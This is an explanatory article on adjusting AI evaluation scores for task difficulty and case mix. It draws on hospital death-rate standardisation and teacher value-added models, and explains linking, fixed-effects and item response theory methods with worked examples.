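# Adjusting AI evaluation scores for task difficulty and case mix

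## Why can raw average scores mislead?

Difficulty adjustment is any calculation that tries to remove the effect of question difficulty from an AI evaluation score. In most evaluations, an AI model or a checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) responds to a set of items, which are prompts, questions or tasks. A person or a program marks each response, and the evaluator reports the average. The gap between two models' averages reflects how each handled its items. If the models answered different items, the gap also depends on which items each one got, and the weaker model can have the higher average.

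### Case mix in hospitals

An AI model's case mix is the make-up of the items it answered. The term comes from medicine, where Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, use it for the distribution of patients' characteristics. When those characteristics affect the chance of dying, they distort any comparison of hospitals' death rates. A hospital that admits dying patients will have more deaths than one that turns them away, however good its doctors are.

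People have argued about comparing raw averages since at least 1863, when Florence Nightingale published figures from the physician William Farr that gave 24 London hospitals a mortality rate above 90%, against an average of 13% for rural ones. Iezzoni (1996), in *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings*, describes the dispute that followed. Much of the gap arose because Farr had wrongly divided a year's deaths by the number of patients present on a single day. Dividing by the year's inpatients brought the London figure down to about 10%. Critics also objected that the hospitals treated different kinds of patients. Many provincial hospitals refused people with tuberculosis or fevers, while the urban ones took everybody, and one anonymous writer mocked comparing "apple-cheeked farm-laborers" with the sickly mechanics of Soho.

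The US government met the same objection in 1986, when the agency that ran Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to release death rates by hospital. Normand and Shahian (2007) recount in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* that critics said the reports took too little account of how ill the patients were. One institution with a strikingly high death rate was a hospice, which cares for dying people. The agency stopped publishing the rates in 1994.

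### Where AI models get different items

AI models in live use receive different mixes of tasks because users do not choose among them at random. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined traffic to hosted models whose weights are public. Among requests with task labels, creative writing dominated those to MiniMax's models, content marketing those to Kimi's, and professional services those to Qwen's. Anthropic (2026) found that users pick Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for tasks that command higher wages. According to The Decoder, 55% of paying users choose Opus for coding and 45% for educational tasks. Records of the code changes that AI agents propose to software projects have the same problem.

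An uneven case mix barely distorts the average, though, if the kinds of item hardly differ in difficulty. Anthropic has put Claude's success rate at 66% on tasks that require a college degree and 70% on tasks that need less than a high school education. Moving half of all traffic from one kind of task to the other would therefore shift the average by two points, but test questions often differ much more in difficulty.

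Some benchmarks renew their questions so that AI models cannot have seen them in training. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes one that replaces about a sixth of its questions in each update and retires the oldest and easiest tasks first. Scores from spring and autumn therefore come from different sets of questions, and the later set is harder by design. The maintainers keep 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and run them on the new questions, which keeps scores comparable among the models that stay on the list.

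On SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard of programming tasks from recent work on public software projects, Kimi K2.5 solved 37.9% of the January 2026 tasks and 58.5% of the February ones. Between the two months, the maintainers also removed an 80-step limit and changed the instructions, so the new tasks may not account for all, or even most, of the rise. Of the 97 rows on the February leaderboard, 63 had no score.

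Such gaps are normal when a comparison uses several benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected results for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about 19%, even after excluding AI models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, covers 782 AI models, and no single benchmark has scores for all of them.

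Adaptive tests deliberately give different AI models different items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) selects questions to suit the AI model being tested, and *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) generates new questions near the limit of what an AI model can do. Strong and weak AI models both succeed about half the time on a well-targeted test, so the raw average gives almost no information about their ability. Both methods instead estimate ability with a formula that accounts for the difficulty of each item.

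Raw averages can also mislead when comparing checkpoints from the same training run. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains an AI model by rewarding good responses to prompts, and training produces an average reward at each step without a separate evaluation. But each step uses a different batch of prompts. If the developer moves on to harder prompts as the AI model improves, the average can stay flat or even fall while the model gets steadily better.

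### A worked example

Take two invented AI models, X and Y, each with 100 prompts.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80% |
| Y | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59% |

X leads Y by 21 points overall, yet Y scores 5 points higher on the easy prompts and 10 points higher on the hard ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in the pooled data disappears or reverses within the subgroups. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) uses this well-known paradox to test AI models' statistical reasoning, with made-up data in which a drug looks beneficial overall but harms patients in every age group.

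The 21-point gap combines two effects. With its own success rates on X's mix of prompts, Y would have scored 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%. Y's harder prompts therefore lowered its average by 27 points (86 minus 59), while its better performance gave it a 6-point advantage (86 minus 80). Someone who sees only the two averages cannot detect either effect. The reversal also does not require a mix as extreme as Y's, because Y's average falls below X's 80% once more than a third of Y's prompts are hard.

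### Direct standardisation

The plainest remedy is to report the easy and hard results separately and leave them separate. If the evaluator wants a single number, direct standardisation supplies one. It takes each AI model's success rate on each kind of item and averages those rates with weights that are the same for every AI model:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the AI model's success rate on items of kind $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of that kind in a target mix the evaluator picks. With a target of half easy and half hard items, X scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65% and Y scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 50 = 72.5%, so Y now leads by 7.5 points.

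*Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) applies this calculation to four routers, programs that decide which AI model should handle a request. Without running new experiments, the paper reweights success rates from four benchmarks under five different mixtures of traffic. One router, Aurelio, came first under all five, so its lead in success rate doesn't depend on which of the five is right. However, on one benchmark Aurelio cost 42 times as much per task as the routers that used only the cheap AI model.

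The method breaks down when an AI model has no results for one kind of item. Nicholl and colleagues illustrate this with two hospitals, one of which admits no children and has death rates 20% higher than the other's among both adults and the elderly. They weight children, adults and the elderly at 25%, 50% and 25%. The worse hospital comes out at 12 deaths per 100 admissions, below the better one's 15, because the children's 25% adds nothing to its total. Rescaling its remaining weights to add up to one raises its rate to 16. The hospitals are then in the right order, but the difference between them is 7% instead of 20%.

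Such gaps are common when categories are detailed. In data on about six million admissions to 146 English hospitals, with over 5,000 combinations of patient traits, every hospital had some combinations with no patients. To get around this, Nicholl and colleagues predict each patient's risk of death from all the traits together, sort patients into ten or twenty bands of risk, and standardise across the bands. AI evaluations could use bands of difficulty in the same way, but if an AI model has never been tested on a hard item, no choice of bands will reveal its success rate on them.

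### Indirect standardisation

Indirect standardisation turns the calculation round. It applies one common set of success rates, $r_k$, to each AI model's own items, which gives the number of successes to expect from a reference performer on those items. The score is the ratio of observed to expected successes:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_k n_k \, p_k}{\sum_k n_k \, r_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of items of kind $k$ that the AI model received. A ratio above 1 means better than the reference. Hospital statisticians use the same formula with deaths in place of successes, so that a high ratio is bad, and call it the standardised mortality ratio. Its attraction is that empty categories do no damage, since they add nothing to either sum.

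For X and Y, the pooled results can serve as the reference: 91% on easy prompts and 48% on hard ones. At those rates, X would have had 82.4 successes on its prompts. It had 80, a ratio of 0.97. Y would have had 56.6 and had 59, a ratio of 1.04. The ratios put the two AI models in the right order, but this is partly luck, because each ratio compares a model with the reference on that model's own prompts, so the two ratios still use different weights.

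Suppose the two AI models swap prompts but stay exactly as good as before, and both are compared with a reference that succeeds on 90% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones. X, now with 80 hard prompts, gets 50 successes where the reference would get 42, a ratio of 1.19. Y, with 20 hard prompts, gets 86 where the reference would get 78, a ratio of 1.10. X has the higher ratio even though it is worse on both kinds of prompt, because both AI models beat this reference mainly on hard prompts and X had more of them.

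Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, prove that the flaw is general. They list five properties that a fair measure should have. One is that a hospital should always rank above another if its death rates are lower in some patient groups and higher in none. The ratio satisfies two of the five if the reference rates come from outside data, and none if they come from the hospitals being compared. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, since Nicholl and colleagues found that the ratio tracked their own directly standardised measure very closely across the 146 English hospitals.

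Shahian and Normand (2008), in *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, studied 4,393 heart-bypass patients at 14 Massachusetts hospitals. Each hospital's patients were similar enough to those of the other hospitals combined to justify comparing it with the average, but some pairs of hospitals had patients too different for a direct comparison. Likewise, an observed-to-expected ratio shows how one AI model did against the reference on the items it received. It should not be used to rank two AI models against each other unless their case mixes are similar.

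### Choosing the target mix

Direct standardisation avoids that problem but needs a target mix, which should depend on what the evaluator wants to know. For X and Y, the mix affects only the size of the gap, from 5 points if every prompt is easy to 10 if every prompt is hard. A third AI model, Z, might succeed on 98% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones. Z would then beat Y only if hard prompts made up less than about 13% of the mix. Either ranking is correct for its own mix, so a firm whose staff send mostly routine requests should prefer Z, while a laboratory that wants help with tasks that AI can barely do should prefer Y.

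An ordinary benchmark average also depends on a choice of target mix, usually one that nobody made on purpose. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, point out that an average gives every question equal weight, so the benchmark's own spread of difficulty acts as the target mix. They also prove that switching to another mix can change the gap between two AI models by at most the distance between the mixes multiplied by how steeply the gap varies with difficulty, so the mix hardly matters if the gap is much the same on easy and hard questions.

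Sun and colleagues recommend that evaluators with no particular use in mind spread tasks evenly across the range of difficulty. Of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined, 10 were far from even. This default is not entirely neutral, because whether a spread is even depends on the scale used to measure difficulty.

### Giving every AI model the same items

If X and Y had answered the same 100 prompts, their case mixes would have been identical, and the raw averages would have ranked them correctly for that mix. When an evaluator can give both systems the same prompts, doing so is better than any adjustment.

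Evaluators often can't test two AI models on the same tasks. The developer may have withdrawn the older model, and in records of live use, the person who sent a request to one model rarely sent it to the other. Even a rerun of the same benchmark may not involve the same tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) explains that tasks that depend on outside websites or software packages can break after release and produce failures unrelated to ability. Repairing a benchmark can also change scores. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected a benchmark of office tasks, and GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% with no change to GPT-4 itself. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI models operate a computer, advises comparing results only within a single release of the benchmark.

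In other cases, a common set of items was possible in principle, but nobody had built one. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) draws its English questions from one benchmark and its questions in Indian languages from another. The AI models averaged 62% on the English questions and 48% on the Indian-language ones. The paper compares results within bands of difficulty and does not attribute the gap to language, because that would require a matched set of translated questions.

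This argument began with hospitals, but Normand and Shahian note that modern public rankings of institutions began in education. The longest-running modern dispute over adjustment is about rating teachers. School systems have rated them with value-added models, which estimate a teacher's contribution to pupils' test scores after allowing for earlier scores and other traits. *Value-Added Measures in Education* (2015) raises the possibility that the best teachers get the hardest students.

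## How do value-added models work?

A value-added model predicts how each pupil would have scored with an average teacher. A teacher's rating is the average gap between their pupils' real scores and those predictions.

### From Tennessee to 43 states

In 1982 William Sanders, who ran a statistical consulting service at the University of Tennessee, read a newspaper article about the governor's plan to pay the best teachers more. According to the article, nobody could identify those teachers from their pupils' test scores. *He's Got Your Number* (Hill, 2000) recounts that Sanders thought the statistical objections were poor. He and a colleague, Robert McLean, wrote to the governor's office and offered to identify the best teachers with a method that an animal breeder at Cornell University had developed. The state sent them three years of scores from Knox County. They wrote up the results in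 1984, but hardly anyone took an interest for several years.

Then a coalition of small rural districts sued the state. A court ordered Tennessee to equalise funding between rural and urban schools, and according to Kupermintz, business leaders pressed the legislature to demand evidence of results as well. A 1992 law raised a sales tax for schools and adopted Sanders's method. *The Tennessee Value-Added Assessment System (TVAAS)* (Sanders and Horn, 1994) gives the timetable: public reports on districts in 1993 and on schools in 1994, then confidential reports on individual teachers by 1995. Teachers asked why a method for farm animals should apply to them. By 2000, according to the head of the state teachers' union, no teacher had lost a job over a poor score.

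Federal money spread the idea through Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion competition for state grants that opened in 2009. Under the rules in the U.S. Department of Education's *Race to the Top Program Executive Summary* (2009), a state could not enter if its laws prevented officials from linking pupils' results to their teachers for evaluation. States could earn 58 of the 500 points for evaluating teachers and principals with pupils' growth "as a significant factor" and for using those evaluations in decisions about training, pay, tenure and dismissal. Tennessee was one of the first two winners and received $502 million. Tech & Learning's *Assessment Done Right* attributes the award partly to the state's value-added system.

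States that wanted relief from the federal school accountability law also had to promise to link teacher evaluations to pupils' results. The number of states using growth data to evaluate teachers rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 in 2015, Education Week (2017) reported, though some used simpler measures than a value-added model. The number had fallen to 34 by 2019, according to Education Week (2019). NCTQ (2022), a group that favours such measures, found that the decline was continuing. Tennessee has kept its value-added system and still uses it to grade schools, according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *2026-27 School Letter Grade Protocol*.

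### The standard equation

Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, review the research on these methods. Their standard equation, slightly simplified, is:

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 X_{it} + \beta_3 S_{it} + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the test score of pupil $i$ in year $t$, and $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the same pupil's score the year before. $X$ stands for the pupil's traits, such as poverty, disability and whether the pupil is still learning English. $S$ describes the class and the school, often through the average traits of the other pupils. $\theta_j$ is the effect of teacher $j$, which the model is meant to estimate. The error term, $\varepsilon$, is everything else that affects the score, such as a cold on the day of the test or a parent's help with homework. The $\beta$s are constants that the statistician estimates from the data.

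Scores are usually measured in standard deviations (SDs), a unit of spread, with the state average at zero. Suppose $\beta_1$ is 0.8 and the other traits make no difference. A pupil who scored 1.0 last year should then score 0.8 this year with an average teacher. If the pupil scores 0.9, that is 0.1 above the expected score. The estimate of $\theta_j$ is roughly the average of these differences over the teacher's class.

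Value-added models adjust mainly for a pupil's score from the previous year. That score reflects the pupil's ability, family and earlier teachers, so it can stand in for a history that nobody recorded. Koedel and colleagues conclude that earlier scores are by far the most important controls.

Parents may help more at home when they think a teacher is weak. School records don't show this, so the teacher effect $\theta_j$ includes the effect of that help. The equation also assumes that a teacher adds the same amount to every pupil's score. A teacher who is excellent with struggling pupils and poor with strong ones still gets a single number, which depends on who is in the class.

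### Gain scores and lagged scores

The simplest value-added models, which economists call gain-score models, set $\beta_1$ to 1. Last year's score can then move to the left of the equation, so the outcome becomes the pupil's gain, $Y_{it} - Y_{i,t-1}$. A lagged-score model instead estimates $\beta_1$ from the data, and the estimate is usually between 0.6 and 0.8.

The choice matters when classes start from different levels. If 80% of a lead or deficit actually carries over, a class that began at 1.0 will end the year at 0.8 with an average teacher. A gain-score model rates that teacher at −0.2, and rates an equally average teacher whose class began at −1.0 at +0.2. Sanders, in *Comparisons Among Various Educational Assessment Value-Added Models*, also warns that simple average gains disadvantage teachers of high-achieving classes when scores in the two years do not rise one for one.

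Lagged-score models also have errors, because last year's test was an imperfect measure of what pupils knew. Noise in a control variable pulls its coefficient toward zero. If 90% of the variation in last year's scores reflects real differences between pupils, the model will estimate a true rate of 0.8 as about 0.72. Its prediction for the class that began at 1.0 is then 0.08 too low, and the teacher is credited with the difference. The lagged-score model therefore corrects too little for where pupils started, but in this example its error is less than half that of the gain-score model, which corrects too much. Koedel and colleagues report that lagged-score models have done better under a broad range of conditions, even though most studies don't adjust for the noise.

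The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Technical Report on the Wisconsin Value-Added Model* (2025) describes a lagged-score model that rates schools rather than teachers. The model uses up to two years of earlier scores in both maths and English, and removes the estimated share of their variance that comes from measurement error before calculating the coefficients.

### Sanders's mixed model

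Sanders took a different route. His statistical model has no earlier score on the right-hand side. It treats all of a pupil's scores, from every year and subject, as outcomes to explain together. The software company SAS, which now sells the method, gives the example of a pupil who has teacher A in third grade, C in fourth and E in fifth. Leaving out the subject, the pupil's three scores are:

$$\begin{aligned} Y_3 &= \mu_3 + \theta_A + \varepsilon_3 \\ Y_4 &= \mu_4 + \theta_A + \theta_C + \varepsilon_4 \\ Y_5 &= \mu_5 + \theta_A + \theta_C + \theta_E + \varepsilon_5 \end{aligned}$$

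where $\mu$ is the average score for the grade. Subtracting the fourth-grade score from the fifth-grade one removes A and C:

$$Y_5 - Y_4 = (\mu_5 - \mu_4) + \theta_E + (\varepsilon_5 - \varepsilon_4)$$

Teacher E's effect is therefore the pupil's gain beyond the average gain, apart from error. Statisticians call this a layered model because it adds each year's teacher effect to those of earlier years. They also call it a mixed model because it combines fixed quantities (the grade averages) with random ones (the teacher effects).

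The main practical advantage of a mixed model is that it can handle missing test scores. In an example from SAS, ten pupils gain an average of 5.8 points. When some of the scores are deleted, averaging the gains of the pupils who still have both tests gives 3.97, and subtracting the first year's average from the second's gives 9.57. A mixed model uses the correlation between the two years' scores to account for the missing ones, and its estimate is again about 5.8. This only works if the pattern of missing scores is unrelated to the teacher. Karl, Yang and Lohr (2013), in *A Correlated Random Effects Model for Nonignorable Missing Data in Value-Added Assessment*, point out that a teacher could raise a class's average by discouraging the weakest pupils from taking the test.

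Layering also assumes that a teacher's effect lasts undiminished, but Koedel and colleagues cite research in which the effect on test scores fell to about a quarter of its original size after three or four years. Karl and colleagues use a more flexible mixed model that gives each teacher a separate effect on each later year's score.

Sanders's models usually leave out poverty, race and other background traits. Sanders and Horn argue that no school system could ever collect all the relevant facts about every child, and that none needs to, because each pupil serves as his or her own "control". If a pupil's home life lowers every score by the same amount, that effect cancels out when gains are calculated. But if it also slows the pupil's progress each year, it lowers the gain and counts against the teacher. In Sanders and Horn's defence, the 1993 results showed no correlation between districts'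 gains and their share of pupils receiving free or reduced-price school meals. That is reassuring about districts, but it is weaker evidence about individual classrooms. A 1995 review by the state comptroller's office, which Hill quotes, complained that the system seemed to attribute all gains to teachers without adequate evidence.

### Fixed and random teacher effects

Sanders treated teacher effects as random, while most academic studies treat them as fixed. With fixed effects, the statistician estimates a separate constant for each teacher, with no restriction on its value. With random effects, the statistician assumes that all the teachers' effects come from one distribution, centred on the average teacher, and estimates its width. A teacher with few pupils then gets a rating close to average. SAS describes this as treating a teacher as average until there is enough data to show otherwise.

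Random-effects models also assume that teachers' effects are unrelated to the control variables. If better teachers tend to get pupils with higher earlier scores, a random-effects regression will attribute some of the teachers' work to those scores. The method in *Value-Added Measures in Education* has the same weakness. It averages the results of all pupils with the same traits, subtracts that average from each pupil's result, and averages what remains for each teacher. If pupils with high earlier scores mostly have good teachers, the subtraction removes part of what those teachers achieved.

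The fixed-effects and random-effects approaches are closely related. *Parameter-Specific Bias Diagnostics in Random-Effects Panel Data Models* (Karl, 2026) shows that a random-effects estimate of a coefficient such as $\beta_1$ approaches the fixed-effects estimate as the assumed spread of the random effects grows. Many analysts also combine the two approaches. Wisconsin, for instance, estimates a fixed effect for each school, then pulls the results toward the state average.

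### Shrinkage

This pull toward the average is shrinkage, and its formula follows from a simple calculation. Let $\hat\theta_j$ be the raw estimate for a teacher with $n$ pupils. It equals the true effect $\theta_j$ plus the average of the pupils' errors. If the errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, their average has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$. Now multiply the raw estimate by some number $k$. Across teachers whose true effects average zero and have variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, the expected squared mistake is:

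$$E\left[(k\hat\theta_j - \theta_j)^2\right] = (1-k)^2\sigma_\theta^2 + k^2\,\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

The first part grows as $k$ falls, because shrinking understates real differences. The second part grows as $k$ rises, because it lets in more noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

$$k = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}$$

This $k$ is the reliability of the estimate, the share of the variance in raw estimates that comes from real differences between teachers. If the teacher-effect SD is 0.15 and the residual SD is 0.6, then with 25 pupils $k$ is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0144), or about 0.61.

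| Pupils | Reliability | A raw estimate of 0.20 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

With 25 pupils, shrinkage cuts the typical error from 0.12 to about 0.09. It can also change how teachers rank. A teacher with a raw estimate of 0.15 from 100 pupils ends up at 0.13, just ahead of a teacher with a raw estimate of 0.20 from 25 pupils. Without shrinkage, the top and bottom of any ranking fill up with teachers who had small classes and good or bad luck. Wisconsin gives the same reason for shrinking the scores of small schools.

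Shrinkage biases the estimates of unusual teachers toward the average. A teacher whose true effect is 0.30, twice the typical size, will on average get an estimate of 0.18 from a class of 25. Koedel and colleagues note that analysts increasingly use shrunken estimates, although two studies found only limited benefits.

The figure of 0.61 is probably too high, because pupils in one class share a room, a timetable and classmates. If something like a disruptive classmate shifts the whole class's scores by an amount with an SD of 0.1, averaging over more pupils in the class doesn't remove that shift, and the reliability with 25 pupils falls to 0.48.

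### The assumption about assignment

Shrinkage deals with noise. It can do nothing about a systematic difference between classes that the controls miss, and so everything above depends on one assumption. Given the controls, a pupil's assignment to a teacher must be unrelated to whatever else affects the score:

$$E[\varepsilon_{it} \mid Y_{i,t-1}, X_{it}, S_{it}, j] = 0$$

This assumption is weaker than random assignment. A head teacher can give all the high scorers to one teacher without biasing the estimate, because the equation includes last year's scores. Assignments based on information that the equation lacks can bias it. Suppose the parents who push hardest to get a certain teacher also help most with homework, and their help adds 0.10 to the class's average score beyond what the controls predict. The teacher's raw estimate then includes the whole 0.10.

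More data makes this worse, because the shrinkage formula treats any difference that persists across many pupils as real. After shrinkage, 0.06 of the undeserved 0.10 remains with 25 pupils and 0.09 remains with 100. Economists have tested the assumption in several ways and still disagree about some of the results.

### From teachers to AI models

The parts of a value-added model have rough counterparts in AI evaluation.

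| Schools | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Teacher | AI model or checkpoint |
| Pupil | Item |
| This year's score | Score of the response to the item |
| Last year's score | Estimated difficulty of the item |
| Pupil's traits | Subject, language or length of the item |
| Class and school | Test conditions, such as a limit on steps |
| Assignment to a class | Whatever decides which AI model gets which item |

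Much of the same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations. For example, noise in difficulty estimates has the same effect as noise in last year's scores. Suppose one AI model's items are easier by 10 points on average, and only half the variation in the difficulty estimates reflects real differences in difficulty. A regression on estimated difficulty will then remove only about 5 of the 10 points.

The assignment assumption also carries over. Among items with the same estimated difficulty and other recorded traits, which AI model got an item must be unrelated to anything else that affects the score. This assumption would fail if users saved their vaguest and messiest requests for the AI model they trusted most, and the difficulty estimate was based only on the topic.

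Shrinkage needs more care, because the formula relies on a large population of teachers to give a meaningful average and spread, and an evaluator may have only a dozen AI models. For checkpoints from one training run, the overall average is a poor target, because pulling the latest checkpoint's score toward the average of all the earlier ones would hide part of the improvement that the developer wants to measure. Shrinkage matters less when there are thousands of items. If AI models' true success rates have an SD of 10 points and the residual SD on a pass-or-fail item is 45 points, the reliability is about 0.55 with 25 items and 0.98 with 1,000.

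Unlike pupils, items also do not learn. A pupil arrives in fifth grade with whatever the fourth-grade teacher taught, which is why statisticians have to account for gains, layers and fading effects. An item is as hard after an AI model has answered it as it was before. The AI model can change, however, if a published item gets into its training data. Tennessee had a similar worry about pupils and teachers who already knew the questions, and its 1992 law required "fresh, non-redundant tests" each year.

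The most useful difference is that an evaluator can give the same item to every AI model, whereas a pupil cannot repeat the year with another teacher. If AI models A and B both answer item $i$, subtracting one score from the other removes everything about the item that affects both equally, including things nobody recorded. The evaluator can also run each AI model on the item ten times and average the scores to reduce the effect of chance. The nearest equivalent in schools is to compare teachers who taught the same pupils in different years. Koedel and colleagues report that this makes the estimates less precise, and it still compares pupils at different ages, such as nine and ten.

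## How are AI scores adjusted for the difficulty of the prompts?

If two AI models answered different items, an evaluator can still compare them using a third model that answered items from both sets. The third model's results show how much harder one set is than the other. Most methods of difficulty adjustment apply this comparison across many models and items at once.

### Linking two sets of items

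Suppose AI model A took an easy set of items, B took a hard set, and C took both.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | – |
| B | – | 0.60 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.55 |

C scored 0.30 lower on the hard set than on the easy set, so the hard set is 0.30 harder. Adding 0.30 to B's raw score of 0.60 puts it on the easy set's scale. B then scores 0.90 and A scores 0.80, although A's raw score was 0.20 higher than B's.

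This ranking depends on C's scores. If C had scored 0.70 on the hard set, the sets would differ by only 0.15 and B would be rated 0.75, behind A, even though A's and B's own results had not changed. B falls behind A whenever C scores above 0.65 on the hard set. C might do unusually well on that set because some of the questions were in its training data, or because its developer concentrated on that subject.

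B's lead of 0.10 is also subject to chance, because it combines the errors in four scores. Its standard error is about 0.09 if each set has 100 items and the errors are independent. It would be about 0.05 if A and B had both taken the easy set and scored 0.80 and 0.90.

Extra links make the comparison more reliable. If nineteen AI models each lost 0.30 on the hard set and a twentieth lost 0.15, B's adjusted score would still be 0.89. But extra links don't help when they are all unusual in the same way, as they might be if all twenty came from a developer that had trained its models on the hard set.

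Without a link between the two item sets, the data cannot show whether B's 0.60 came from a strong AI model on hard items or a weak one on easier items. Difficulty adjustment therefore needs overlap, meaning items that both AI models answered or a chain of other AI models that connects the two sets. For example, one AI model might have answered both easy and medium items and another both medium and hard items, though each step in the chain adds its own error.

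### Two-way fixed effects

Two-way fixed effects is a regression that does this linking for any number of AI models and items:

$$Y_{mi} = \alpha_m - \delta_i + \varepsilon_{mi}$$

Here $Y_{mi}$ is the score of AI model $m$ on item $i$, $\alpha_m$ is the AI model's ability, $\delta_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $\varepsilon_{mi}$ is everything else. The regression estimates one constant for each AI model and one for each item by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The item's constant takes the place of the pupil's earlier score and recorded traits in the value-added equation. ForecastBench, a leaderboard for forecasts of future events, adjusts its scores this way.

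Adding 0.1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point, either by setting one item's difficulty to zero or by making the difficulties average zero. In the example, treating each set as one item and giving the easy set a difficulty of zero leaves four unknowns and four scores. The solution is 0.80 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.85 for C and 0.30 for the difficulty of the hard set. It fits the scores exactly, leaving no errors that could show whether C is a strange link.

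If the data fall into two groups with no overlap, each group needs its own zero point, and ability estimates can't be compared across the groups. Some statistical software sets the second zero point automatically and still prints a full list of ratings, so evaluators should check for overlap before fitting a statistical model.

The regression also assumes that every AI model scores 0.30 lower on the hard set than on the easy set. That cannot hold near the ends of the scale. If B had scored 0.75 on the hard set, its rating would be an impossible 1.05, and an AI model that scores 0.20 on the easy set cannot score 0.30 lower on the hard set.

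### The one-parameter model

Item response theory avoids impossible scores by putting ability and difficulty through an S-shaped curve. Its simplest version is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

$$P(Y_{mi} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_m - b_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the AI model's ability and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by $e$, or about 2.7. Every item's curve has the same slope, which fixes the size of the unit, so the evaluator again only has to choose a zero point.

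Under this formula, the odds for A divided by the odds for B equal $e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}$ on every item. Truong and Koyejo (2025) stress in *AI Measurement Science* that the item's difficulty cancels, so the comparison doesn't depend on which item the evaluator uses. They also prove that the number of correct answers contains all the information that a set of responses gives about ability. The one-parameter model therefore ranks AI models exactly as their raw averages do if they all answered every item, and can change the order only if they answered different items.

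In the linking example, C's scores of 0.85 and 0.55 have log-odds of 1.73 and 0.20, so the hard set is 1.53 units harder. B's 0.60 on the hard set corresponds to 0.87 on the easy set, instead of the 0.90 obtained by adding the raw difference of 0.30. A score of 0.75 would correspond to 0.93 instead of 1.05. If C had scored 0.70 on the hard set, B's adjusted score would be 0.78, two points behind A instead of five.

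The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates new AI models with this formula. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted the formula to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks and set the scale so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. CAISI had a DeepSeek result for only part of one hacking benchmark, so it used item response theory to estimate a score of 32% on the full benchmark.

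CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including cybersecurity and mathematics, so the ratings still depend on the chosen mix of subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2 overall. When the ratings were fitted separately to cybersecurity tasks, however, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, which came out two months after GPT-5.2.

### The two-parameter model

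Some items separate strong from weak AI models better than others do. The two-parameter model gives each item its own slope, $a_i$, as well as a difficulty:

$$P(Y_{mi} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the formula to whole benchmarks in its *Methodology* and compares two that are equally difficult. When an AI model's rating rises from 140 to 150, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. ARC-AGI therefore separates AI models in that range much better, but it barely separates those far above or below it, since they all score near 100% or near zero.

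The evaluator now has to choose the scale's unit as well as its zero point, because multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten leaves every prediction unchanged.

When items have different slopes, the estimate of ability depends on a weighted total in which each correct answer counts in proportion to its item's slope. As *Position* (2025) points out, two AI models with the same accuracy can then receive different ability estimates. This weighting makes sense for measuring one underlying ability as precisely as possible, but less sense for a buyer who wants to know what share of tasks an AI model will complete, because an item with a steep slope is not necessarily important.

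A three-parameter version adds a minimum success rate for lucky guesses, which would be about 25% on a question with four options. All three versions assume that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one item doesn't make success on another more or less likely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that some AI benchmarks may break this assumption. Ten questions about one passage would break it, since a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong.

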